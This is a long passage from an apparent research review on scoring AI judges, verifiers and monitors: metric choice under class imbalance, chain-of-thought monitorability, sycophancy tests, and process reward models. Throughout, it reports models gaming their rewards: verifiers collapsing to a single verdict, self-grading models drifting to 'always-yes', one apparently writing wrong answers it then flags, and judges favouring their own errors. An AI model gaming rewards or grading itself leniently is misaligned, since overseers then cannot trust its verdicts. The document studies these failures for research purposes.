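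*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) uses F1 partly to guard against class imbalance. In this benchmark, 17 language models judged answers to questions in mathematics, code and other subjects, and 51.63% of the answers were wrong. The paper compares each model with random guessing, which has an F1 of 50.8 out of 100, but flagging every answer as wrong would have scored 68.1. When the models saw worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.0 and the other 14 models tested that way scored below 68.1.

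F1 did expose the opposite tendency, flagging too few answers. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, had an F1 of 41.0 when one prompt led it to flag 22% of the answers, and 11.8 when another led it to flag 4.8%. A researcher tuning prompts on this benchmark would have had good reason to make such a model flag more answers, whether or not it could tell right answers from wrong ones. Listing the constant policies next to random guessing would have shown this without further experiments.

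### The harmonic mean in critique benchmarks

Several benchmarks for critics of mathematical reasoning, including ProcessBench, report a different score, also called F1. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed items and the accuracy on sound ones. The base rate does not affect it, and a constant policy scores zero. The harmonic mean cannot exceed twice the smaller accuracy, so a critic that misses nearly all the errors scores low even if it accepts nearly all the correct work.

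*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used this score on a small model that writes a critique after each step of its own reasoning. After supervised training on critiques written by GPT-5, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct final answers and caught 11.4% of the wrong ones, on average over five sets of problems. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 55.1%, but its average harmonic mean was only 20.0 out of 100, which made it obvious that the model approved nearly everything. Reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy on correct answers to 89.8% but raised its accuracy on wrong ones to 42.6%, and the average harmonic mean rose to 56.1.

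A critic with a low harmonic mean can still have learned something. A fair coin is right on half the items of each kind, so it scores 50, while the supervised critic scores 20.0. Yet the critic's verdicts carry some information, with a Peirce score of 0.10, while the coin's carry none and its Peirce score is zero. The squared g-mean also ranks the coin higher, at 0.25 against about 0.11 for the critic. Both the harmonic mean and the squared g-mean measure balance as well as discrimination, so a researcher who wants to know whether a lopsided critic has learned anything should also check Peirce's score.

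### The dispute over base rates

Researchers disagree about whether a judge's score should depend on the base rate. This matters for monitorability, which is how well an outside monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts (its chain of thought).

The blog post *CoT monitorability* uses a thought experiment to argue for the g-mean, the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates. One monitor watches five models, catching 99% of the misbehaviour in each and correctly passing 99% of the good behaviour. The models are therefore equally easy to monitor, but they misbehave at different rates, from 90% of the time down to 1%. The monitor's F1 is 0.99 on the model that misbehaves 90% of the time and, by the post's own formula, 0.66 on the one that misbehaves 1% of the time (the post prints 0.33). Judged by F1, the best-behaved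 model would seem the hardest to monitor, whereas the g-mean is 0.99 for all five.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the g-mean squared in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* to test whether models that learn to reason in fewer words become harder to monitor. They added a cue to a question, such as a hint about what the user wants to hear, and asked a monitor whether the cue had influenced the answer.

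They could not tell which answers the cue caused, because a model may give the cued answer even without being influenced by the cue. They used the change in how often the model gave that answer to set a minimum for the share the cue caused. If the model gave it 60% of the time with the cue and 30% without, the cue caused at least half of the cued answers, and a monitor that flags half of them gets a full score for its catch rate. A monitor that flags every answer would also get a full catch-rate score, so only accuracy on uninfluenced answers can expose it.

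Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy on similar grounds, for cases where developers use a judge to compare how often different models misbehave. If a model's true rate of violations is x, the judge reports

measured rate = catch rate × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. With the example detector, true rates of 2% and 4% are measured as 11.4% and 12.8%, so a gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.4. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. This reasoning requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails if the judge favours the outputs of models related to itself.

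One of their examples compares two safety judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Collot and colleagues call A the better judge and say that the other scores rank the wrong judge higher. That goes a little far. A larger J gives a larger measured gap, but A's extra false alarms also add sampling noise. Dividing J by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so near this base rate the two judges would be about equally good at showing that one model misbehaves more than another.

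In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy out of three found the best one for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulations drew catch rates and false alarm rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were worse than guessing. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because developers usually choose between judges that are all better than guessing.

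A score built only from the catch rate and the false alarm rate ignores the base rate, so it cannot show what fraction of alarms are false. In the thought experiment with five models, half of the alarms on the best-behaved model are false. That fraction is irrelevant to how transparent the model is, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to investigate the alarms.

Very different judges can also get the same score on a single measure. *CoT monitorability* compares a monitor that catches 64% of misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm with one that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is misbehaviour. Both have a g-mean squared of 0.64. On 1,000 items with 20 flaws, the first would catch 12.8 flaws on average with no false alarms, and the second would catch 16 with 196 false alarms. The second therefore raises about 61 false alarms for each extra flaw it catches, which may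 be reasonable for a monitor guarding against sabotage but unreasonable for one that checks homework.

Balanced accuracy does distinguish these two monitors (0.82 against 0.80), but only by fixing how many false alarms count as much as one missed flaw. It ranks judges exactly as the average reward does when the reward for a correct flag is the class-balancing weight, (1 − π)/π, so at a base rate of 2% one missed flaw counts as much as 49 false alarms. In the comparison of safety judges, one missed violation counts as much as about 11 false alarms. Judge A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or 4 per additional violation caught, so balanced accuracy ranks A higher. If a violation were worth only three false alarms, B would be the better choice.

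The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Scores that leave out the base rate suit comparisons between datasets or between models that misbehave at different rates. A decision about using a judge should rest on the expected reward at the real base rate and costs. Given those costs, readers can calculate the expected reward from the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate. The same three numbers give every other score in this section except the two areas, so a paper that reports them lets readers choose their own measure. Collot and colleagues also advise checking each class's error rate alongside balanced accuracy.

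### Tests with only one kind of item

None of these scores helps if a test contains only one kind of item, such as BrokenArXiv or a refusal test with only harmful requests. Two studies from August 2026 show the same weakness in tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) asked models each true-or-false question twice, once alone and once after a user had stated an opinion. Their sycophancy score is the share of answers that change. A model that always says "true" never changes its answer, so it gets a perfect score of zero.

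They trained with GRPO and used a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys in which nobody knows the right answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, each with an answer and a prediction of how often people would say "true". The reward has two parts:

information score = log(share of responses giving this answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = −(divergence of the prediction from the actual split of answers)

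The average in the first part is a geometric mean. An answer scores higher when it is more common than predicted, and a prediction scores higher when it is closer to the actual split of answers. Neither part requires the correct answer.

With both parts, the method cut the share of changed answers on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy after the user gave an opinion from 80% to 93%. A constant answer cannot explain the higher accuracy, because about half the statements were true.

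When the reward was the information score alone, the model collapsed onto a single answer. Under the training prompt, its share of changed answers fell by 24 points, a statistically significant drop and a larger one than the 19 points achieved with the full reward. Judged on sycophancy alone, the collapsed model would have looked better than the one trained with the full reward, even though its accuracy after the user's opinion dropped by 25 points.

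The same weakness affected which version of a model was kept. Mytsyk and colleagues saved copies during training and kept the one with the lowest sycophancy score. For Phi-3, another small model, this was a degenerate copy that gave the same answers with and without the user's opinion. They replaced it by hand with an earlier copy that was right 84% of the time with the opinion and 88% without it. They needed the correct answers to choose that copy, although the method was meant to make those answers unnecessary.

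Training would not have repaired the collapse either, because every reward is zero if all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with complete confidence.

Their second test counted how many turns passed before the model first gave way to a user who pushed back over five turns. A model that never varied its answer would do well in two of the test's three parts. The third part offered two options and put the correct one first or second at random, so a model that always made the same choice would last about 2.5 turns on average. Phi-3 reached 2.96 after training, slightly better than a constant choice.

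A more direct remedy is to add test items on which the constant answer is wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures two rates. The yielding rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user merely objects, and the updating rate is how often it corrects a wrong answer when given real evidence. A model that never changes its answer scores zero on both, which is the best possible yielding rate but the worst possible updating rate.

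Four open models were trained on examples of keeping a correct answer under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this cut the yielding rate of Llama-3.1-8B by 32.9 points, but it also cut the updating rate by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user stated it. If updating counts as a catch and yielding as a false alarm, the analogue of Peirce's score fell by 16 to 21 points, which means the model became worse at distinguishing evidence from insistence.

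Across the four models and four datasets, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In 9 of those 12, at least one of the two updating rates also fell, sometimes by only a point or two. Training on both behaviours together reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

Pressure training can reduce yielding without reducing updating. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the same training cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by about 10. If only yielding had been measured, both this run and the fact-checking run would have looked successful.

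## Critics and verifiers that settle on one verdict

A verifier that sees mostly wrong answers in training can learn to reject everything. Yang, Guo and colleagues had this problem with their True-or-False verifier. They first trained a solver with GRPO and saved the solutions it wrote during training. A small model with access to the correct solution then critiqued the saved ones, and they kept only the critiques that reached the right verdict. Because the base model sometimes just repeated its instructions, they used supervised training on these critiques to teach the verifier how to write a critique. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the right verdict.

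Yang, Guo and colleagues found that the verifier quickly shifted toward answering "False" to everything when about 75% of the solutions were wrong. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers stopped this shift, and both the reward and the F1 score rose gradually during training.

Always flagging earned an average reward of 0.75 per item in the first run. A verifier beats that only if it passes right solutions more than three times as often as wrong ones. The example detector would beat it, since it passes 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Always flagging was therefore the best policy only for a verifier too weak to meet that threshold. It is unclear whether this verifier was that weak when reinforcement learning began. It may also have leaned toward "False" already, because most of the critiques it had learned from were of wrong solutions.

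The verifier trained on balanced data improved on majority voting. With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, a majority vote over 16 answers solved 55.7% of the test problems. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores gave 55.5% after supervised training alone and 58.2% after reinforcement learning on balanced data. A verifier that rejects everything would not have changed the majority vote's result. With a 7-billion-parameter solver and verifier, the gain over the majority vote was smaller, from 61.8% to 63.0%.

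*RL Tango* (2025) had reported the same collapse four months earlier. It trains a solver and a verifier in alternation, and the solver's early answers are mostly wrong. With ordinary GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter verifier soon labeled every solution incorrect. This also hurt the solver, whose reward included the verifier's grades for each step. As a remedy, *RL Tango* gave larger updates to the rarer class. The collapse does not depend on dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, which *RL Tango* did and Yang, Guo and colleagues did not. By September 2025 some developers were balancing the classes as a precaution, as *SCI-Verifier* (2025) did for a verifier of scientific answers.

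Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *CoVerRL* that when a model checks its own answers, settling on one verdict can also make the answers worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answered each problem many times, and its most common answer counted as right. It then checked an answer and wrote a new one if it rejected the first. In a baseline that combined two existing methods, the share of right answers the model accepted fell to nearly zero, while the share of wrong answers it rejected rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

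Class imbalance is probably not the main cause here. Before training, the model solved 43% of MATH500, a test from the same collection as the training problems. The most common answer to a question is at least as frequent among the samples as the right answer, so on similar problems at most about 57% of the answers would count as wrong. Pan and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the model learning too much from wrong answers, which vary more than answers that match the majority. Their method uses equal numbers of each class and avoids the collapse, but it also replaces Proximal Policy Optimization with GRPO, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

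### How the share of right answers sets the lean

Yang, Wang and colleagues derive the pull on a critic that earns 0.7 for each right verdict. They write E[R] for the share of answers that are right, P1 for the share of right answers the critic passes, and P2 for the share of wrong answers it flags. E[R] is therefore 1 − π, P1 is one minus the false alarm rate, and P2 is the catch rate. The critic earns on average

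0.7 × E[R] × P1 + 0.7 × (1 − E[R]) × P2

On a balanced test, the same critic would earn V = 0.35 × (P1 + P2). Solving this for P2 and substituting gives

expected reward = 0.7 × (2E[R] − 1) × P1 + 2 × (1 − E[R]) × V

Yang, Wang and colleagues assume that P1 + P2 stays fixed from one training step to the next, because a critic that passes more right answers tends to flag fewer wrong ones. This also fixes V, so only the first term can change. If fewer than half the answers are right, lowering P1 raises the reward.

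As the share of right answers rose from about 10% to about 45% during the training run, the coefficient of P1 went from −0.56 to −0.07. The reward favoured flagging throughout, but only about an eighth as strongly by the end.

P1 + P2 − 1 is Peirce's score, so the assumption means that the critic becomes more or less inclined to flag answers without getting better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That is reasonable for one small step, but it cannot hold through a full collapse. A critic that starts with P1 at 0.9 and P2 at 0.8 can raise P2 by lowering P1 only until P2 reaches 1, when P1 is still 0.7. To flag everything, it must also lose its ability to discriminate. The derivation therefore explains why a critic starts to favor flagging, but it explains a full collapse only if the critic could hardly discriminate at the start.

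In an experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues, class imbalance biased the model toward one verdict but did not make it give that verdict every time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write both answers and critiques, and tested three ways of choosing which answers to critique. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Answers used for critique training | Critique accuracy | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
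|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random sample with reweighted rewards | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| One right and one wrong answer per question | 78.6% | 59.3% |

Critique accuracy was 3.7 points lower with random sampling than with the one-to-one filter, but a constant verdict would have scored only 50% on these balanced tests. One possible reason accuracy did not fall further is that the critic had already learned from 1,339 critiques by GPT-5.

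The reweighted reward is 0.35/E[R] for a correct pass and 0.35/(1 − E[R]) for a correct flag. When 10% of answers are right, these are 3.5 and 0.39, so the two classes carry equal total weight. Reweighting recovered about two thirds of the loss. This is more than might be expected, since standard GRPO cancels such weights in any group with only two reward values. The recovery was probably this large because Yang, Wang and colleagues put answers and critiques into the same groups, which can then contain more than two values.

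The filter's remaining 1.2-point advantage may come from something other than balance, because the filter also drops every question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and it supplies a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A difference this small could also be chance, since the comparison doesn't report the spread across repeated runs.

Small changes in the rewards also affect how readily the critic flags answers. When Yang, Wang and colleagues set the reward at 0.8 for a correct flag and 0.6 for a correct pass, the critic passed fewer of the right answers, but the answers it passed were more often right. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect. A developer who knows which error is worse can set the rewards to make that error less common.

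### Models that write the answers they judge

A model that judges its own answers can change the base rate as well as its verdicts. In the critique-only training of Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model that judged fresh answers it wrote during training drifted into writing wrong answers and calling them all wrong. It ended up much worse than a version that judged a fixed set of answers prepared in advance. Once every answer is wrong, always flagging earns the full 0.7. Always passing would earn just as much if every answer were right, but right answers are harder to write than wrong ones.

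The setup gives little direct support for Yang, Wang and colleagues' description of the wrong answers as deliberate. They discarded the answers and updated the model only on its critiques, so training never directly rewarded the text of a wrong answer. The experiment also does not distinguish deliberate errors from a feedback loop. Training on "wrong" verdicts could damage the model's answers too, so more of them would be wrong and flagging them would be rewarded even more often.

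The problem disappeared when the answers were also rewarded, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fresh answers worked better than fixed ones.

Those experiments still checked verdicts against an answer key. A model that grades itself without one can drift toward passing everything. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B wrote a response, answered the checklist about it, and earned more reward the more often it answered "yes".

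Dash and colleagues measured the result on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the model's reward rose. They call this always-yes collapse.

This kind of collapse can happen without class imbalance. Here the "yes" itself is the reward, so passing every response earns the maximum whether 1% or 99% of them are flawed. A verifier rewarded for agreeing with true labels would lose reward whenever it passed a flawed response.

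Dash and colleagues give two causes. The first, which they call gradient coupling, follows from using the same weights to write and to judge. Let g(y) be the chance that the model writes response y, and r(y) the score it gives that response. The expected reward is the sum of g(y) × r(y) over all responses, and a small change in the weights changes it by

sum of (change in g(y)) × r(y) + sum of g(y) × (change in r(y))

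The first part comes from writing responses that score higher, and the second from giving higher scores to the responses the model already writes. The second part is zero if the verifier is separate. If the model and verifier share weights, both parts raise the reward, but only the first can improve the responses.

The second cause is correlated priors. The responses a model most readily produces may also be the ones it judges too generously. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found such a bias in models that answer questions about medical images. Verifiers judged wrong answers from six models without being told which model had written them. Even after the analysis controlled for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

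In another experiment, Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier, which helps separate the two causes. At first, the copy has the same blind spots as the model it judges, but training cannot make it more lenient. After 200 steps, the score was 73.83%, almost unchanged from the start. A separate verifier with 20 billion parameters raised it to 82.41% in the same number of steps. Shared blind spots may explain why a model learns so little from its own judgments, while the 19-point fall seems to require shared weights. The evidence is incomplete because the frozen-copy run was half as long as the one that collapsed.

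### Stabilising a model that grades itself

Dash and colleagues used three measures to prevent the collapse. They sampled several verdicts on each checklist question and used the share of "yes" verdicts, which makes the reward less noisy. They also trained the model as a verifier, partly on examples with known labels and partly on its own recent responses. For its own responses, they counted a requirement as met if at least 75% of the verdicts were "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% were, and ignored the rest. Finally, they penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had not passed the whole checklist.

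| Training setup | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.89% |
| Known labels, 3 verdicts per question, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Same, with penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Same, with the model's own recent responses added | 76.27% |
| Same, with 8 verdicts per question | 77.02% |

Each change added 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is four or five prompts out of 541, so any single gain could be due to chance. The total gain of 3.1 points is more convincing, though much smaller than the gain with the separate verifier. All four trained versions used known labels and the penalty, so the results do not show how much either contributes. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, so they show that training can begin without a collapse, but not that it would still be stable at step 400.

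The penalty did better at the lower weight, probably because it applies to a whole response. If the response meets three requirements and fails a fourth, the penalty also discourages the three correct "yes" verdicts.

These measures are also better at preventing a collapse than reversing one. If the model passes every response on every requirement, there is nothing to penalize, and the model's own verdicts label every requirement as met. The model is still wrong on some examples with known labels, but it learns from them through GRPO, which gives no signal when all the sampled verdicts agree.

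A longer experiment shows the risk of letting a verifier supply its own labels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied models that both create and judge images. As the image generator changed, a frozen verifier's agreement with an outside panel declined. Updating the verifier every 2,000 steps, on new images that it had labelled itself, helped only briefly. Over five rounds, the peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Freezing the verifier stops it from becoming more lenient but leaves it out of date, and updating it safely requires labels from another source.

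### Fixed verdicts without training on the task

Some models give almost the same verdict every time without training on the task. In *MARQ*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked three models to review 13 engineering requirements for a robotic device for the International Space Station. The models checked each requirement against eight criteria, such as whether it was complete or unambiguous. A panel of three people had agreed on the right answer for each of the 104 judgments. Each model did the whole review 100 times with only short definitions of the criteria and 100 times with a list of expert rules added.

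On completeness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol flagged at least 91% of the sound requirements in every run, with a median of 100%. The expert rules made no difference. The published error rates imply that 11 of the 13 requirements were sound on this criterion, so a model that flags them all is right about only two. The model may flag so many because a reviewer can nearly always think of something a requirement leaves out. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the rules cut the median false alarm rate from 73% to 9%, but they also reduced the median number of flawed requirements it caught from two to one.

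Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, judged whether 13 requirements followed a standard pattern and style, and 10 did not. By the median rates, it flagged nothing without the rules and everything with them. Switching from one constant verdict to the other raises accuracy from 23% to 77% and F1 from 0 to 0.87, while Peirce's score stays at zero.

The average rates are less extreme. Gemma's catch rate rose from 9% to 81% and its false alarm rate from 22% to 67%, which raised its Peirce score from −0.13 to 0.14. Shefa and colleagues count this criterion among Gemma's strongest improvements, but much of the improvement came from flagging more cases overall.

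Across all the criteria, 30 of the 104 judgments were flawed. Never flagging anything would therefore be right 71% of the time, which equals Claude Opus 5's median accuracy without the rules. It is also more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, both without the rules (65%) and with them (68%). Shefa and colleagues rely mainly on precision and F1 because of this imbalance. Their 100 repetitions measure each model's consistency, but the sample is still only 13 requirements, so a single judgment can greatly change the result on some criteria.

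Before any training as verifiers, small models often lean toward accepting answers. Pan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B check its own answers to AIME24, a set of hard contest problems. It solved 5.2% of the problems, and its verdicts were right 12.9% of the time. If both figures describe the same kind of attempts, the model caught at most about 14% of its wrong answers. After training with their method, its verdicts were right 58.8% of the time, a large improvement. But the model still solved only 14.6% of the problems, so rejecting every answer would have been right about 85% of the time.

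*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes the same early leniency in verifiers of mathematical proofs and explains how GRPO can strengthen it. Standard GRPO averages the update over the length of each critique, so each word in a short critique counts for more than each word in a long one. Early in training, many approvals are short and superficial. When one of them happens to be right, GRPO reinforces its words more strongly than those of a long critique that correctly finds an error. This pushes the verifier toward approving proofs even if the training data are balanced.

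### From small models to larger ones

The language models that collapsed in these training experiments had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and most were trained on mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues list larger models and other subjects as open questions, and Dash and colleagues list larger models and longer training.

If 75% of the answers are wrong, a model of any size earns 0.75 per item on average by flagging every answer as wrong. Gradient coupling also applies at any size, because a larger model that grades itself can still raise its reward by becoming more lenient.

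A larger model usually starts out as a better judge. If the answers it judges come from a strong solver and are mostly right, the reward pushes it toward passing every answer rather than rejecting them all.

This can make the task harder for the verifier. Only 3.5% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers to the ArXivMath questions were wrong. If both kinds of right verdict earn the same reward, a verifier of those answers scores higher than one that never flags an error only if its catch rate is more than 27.6 times its false alarm rate. With a 1% false alarm rate, it has to catch at least 28% of the errors, and with a 4% rate, even catching them all would not be enough. None of these experiments trained a strong verifier on answers that were nearly all right, so they don't show whether better judgment would make up for the rarer errors.

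Balancing right and wrong answers is also unusually easy in mathematics, because developers can use an answer key to identify the wrong ones and select equal numbers of each. Someone training a monitor for an agent's logs may not know which logs contain misconduct, and may have very few examples of it.

There is some evidence that developers of larger models take the problem seriously. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production model from the Chinese company Meituan that is far larger than the models in these experiments. During reinforcement learning, the model starts checking its own answers when it stops getting better at writing them. The developers concentrate this training on hard cases and tie its influence to the quality of the answers to avoid "degenerate shortcut behaviors". They report that self-checking sped up training and improved the answers,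 but this does not show how often a model of that size would settle on one verdict without the precautions.

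## Step graders that approve too much

Most steps are sound even in wrong solutions, so the step labels that process reward models learn from remain imbalanced after right and wrong answers are balanced.

PRM800K, the collection of human step labels that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Only 14.2% of the solutions are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are. Much of this gap comes from how OpenAI collected the labels. Labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current grader had scored highly, and they stopped at the first wrong step. A wrong solution therefore contributes one flawed step and all the sound steps before it. In a small first phase, when labellers judged several alternatives for each step, 85.1% of the solutions were correct but only 58.6% of the steps were.

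Some of the other 26.9% of steps are correct but were labelled "neutral" because they made no progress. *Athena* (2025) reports 76% good, 12% neutral and 12% bad steps in PRM800K, so the base rate of flawed steps is closer to 12%. A grader that approved every step would agree with about 88% of those labels. According to *Checking the Checkers*, about 20% of the labels are wrong, which also makes the rare class hard to learn.

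Increasing the share of flawed steps in the training data does little on its own. *Athena* trained a grader on data in which 21% of the steps were flawed and used it to pick the best of eight answers to each visual mathematics problem. Showing the grader solutions with errors two, five or ten times as often during training raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 74.8% to at most 75.2%.

### Which way existing graders lean

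*PRMBench* (2025), a test of step graders, found that many open models tend to approve steps. Two of them passed over 95% of the sound steps but caught only 17% of the flawed ones on average. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares five graders on the same test. The reported precision figures imply that about 14% of the test's steps are flawed, and the accuracy column below uses that base rate.

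| Grader | Sound steps passed | Flawed steps caught | Peirce's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 0.26 | 86% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.17 | 85% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 0.34 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.41 | 79% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.26 | 55% |
| Always-approve | 100% | 0% | 0 | 86% |

None of the five graders is clearly more accurate than the constant policy of approving everything. GPT-4o, which has the best Peirce's score, is 7 points less accurate than that policy.

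Agrawal and colleagues write that existing graders consistently approve too much, but their own table includes a counterexample. GenPRM-7B catches nearly three quarters of the flawed steps and wrongly flags almost half of the sound ones. Its Peirce's score equals that of Qwen-PRM-7B, so by that measure the two are equally good at telling flawed steps from sound ones, though GenPRM-7B leans toward rejection and Qwen-PRM-7B toward approval. GPT-4o also leans toward approval, even though it is a general-purpose model rather than a dedicated step grader. Lopsided step labels are therefore a plausible cause of leniency but not the only one.

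They also blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss. But when flaws are rare, even a grader with accurate probabilities can approve too many flawed steps because its cutoff is 0.5.

### Training on pairs of steps

The method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, PRISM, trains the grader on comparisons. Each pair has a sound step and a flawed step that could follow the same problem and the same earlier steps. The loss is

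loss = −log σ(score of sound step − score of flawed step)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A grader that gives every step the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair. Approving everything therefore earns nothing, however rare flawed steps are in the original data. But adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not settle how many steps clear a fixed cutoff.

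Suppose the sound step scores 0.85 and the flawed one 0.80. The steps are already in the right order, which is what a search needs. The pairwise loss would only widen the gap, but cross-entropy would push the flawed step's score hard toward zero. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this can lower the sound step's score too, because the two steps may share most of their reasoning.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong next step. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the roots may be correct but come too early if they are stated before the algebra. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. It also teaches the grader to penalise out-of-order steps, so the grader might mark down a strong solver who skips ahead.

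Training began with pairs that the existing grader separated easily and moved on to pairs with closer scores. The researchers dropped every pair in which the grader scored the flawed step higher, because they considered such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. This left about 132,000 pairs but removed some of the worst false passes.

| Further training of Qwen-PRM-7B | False pass rate | False alarm rate |
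|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Same, from easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM (pairwise, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra pairs helped much more with the pairwise loss than with cross-entropy. Ordering the pairs by difficulty made almost no difference with 12,000 pairs, and there is no unordered run with 132,000 to compare. The recipe also worked on ReasonEval-7B. Its false pass rate fell from 78.8% after the first round to 61.7% after the fourth, while its false alarm rate rose from 4.2% to 13.6%.

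On 1,000 PRMBench steps, PRISM would catch about 31 more flaws than the original grader and raise about 72 more false alarms. This reduces total harm if a false pass is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Plain accuracy falls from about 87% to 82%.

A stricter cutoff might have achieved much of the fall in false passes, from 69.3% to 47.1%, without any training. If the scores of sound and flawed steps followed two bell curves of equal width, raising the original grader's cutoff until it gave 12.7% false alarms would also have cut its false passes to about 47%. Real scores may not follow such curves, and Agrawal and colleagues show that PRISM trades off the two errors better across a range of cutoffs. So the training probably improved the grader, but the fall in false passes is weak evidence that it did.

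The training and test data also overlap somewhat, because PRMBench was built from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes graders trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for that reason. The overlap cannot explain the whole result, since the cross-entropy run used the same training data and gained little.

On ProcessBench, whose score is the harmonic mean described earlier, PRISM's gains mostly disappear. The score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on the easiest of its four problem sets and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the others. The share of errors the grader found rose by 2 to 6 points, but its accuracy on sound solutions fell by 3 to 13 points.

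### The ceiling on best-of-N selection

A common use of a grader is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the grader picks one. Let p be the share of answers that are right, α the false pass rate and β the false alarm rate. Suppose the grader gives only a verdict, and the choice among the answers it passes is random. It passes a share

q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

of all answers, and at least one of N answers passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With enough samples this is nearly certain. The chance that the chosen answer is right is then the share of passed answers that are right:

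ceiling = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

With no false alarms, this becomes p/(p + (1 − p)α). For p = 0.3, a false pass rate of 69.3% gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.693), or about 0.38, and a rate of 47.1% gives about 0.48. More samples cannot raise either figure. A grader that always approves has α = 1, so its ceiling is p, the same as without selection.

When some wrong answers pass, false alarms lower the ceiling further, because they remove right answers from the pool. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false passes limit the result while false alarms only delay it, but the claim about false alarms holds only when α is zero. With the measured false alarm rates included, the ceilings are 0.37 for the original grader and 0.44 for PRISM. GenPRM-7B, which flags too much, reaches 0.46.

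These rates describe single steps, while the formula uses verdicts on whole answers. Suppose every answer has 20 steps, a wrong answer has one flawed step, the grader's errors are independent, and an answer passes only if all its steps do. The ceilings stay at 0.37 and 0.44, because the other 19 steps are equally likely to pass in a right answer and a wrong one. But each extra step is another chance for a false alarm, so the original grader passes 34% of all answers and PRISM only 4.5%. If an answer is picked at random when none passes, accuracy with 8 samples is 0.37 for the original grader and 0.34 for PRISM. With 64 samples, PRISM is ahead at 0.43. A search with few samples may therefore do better with the more lenient grader.

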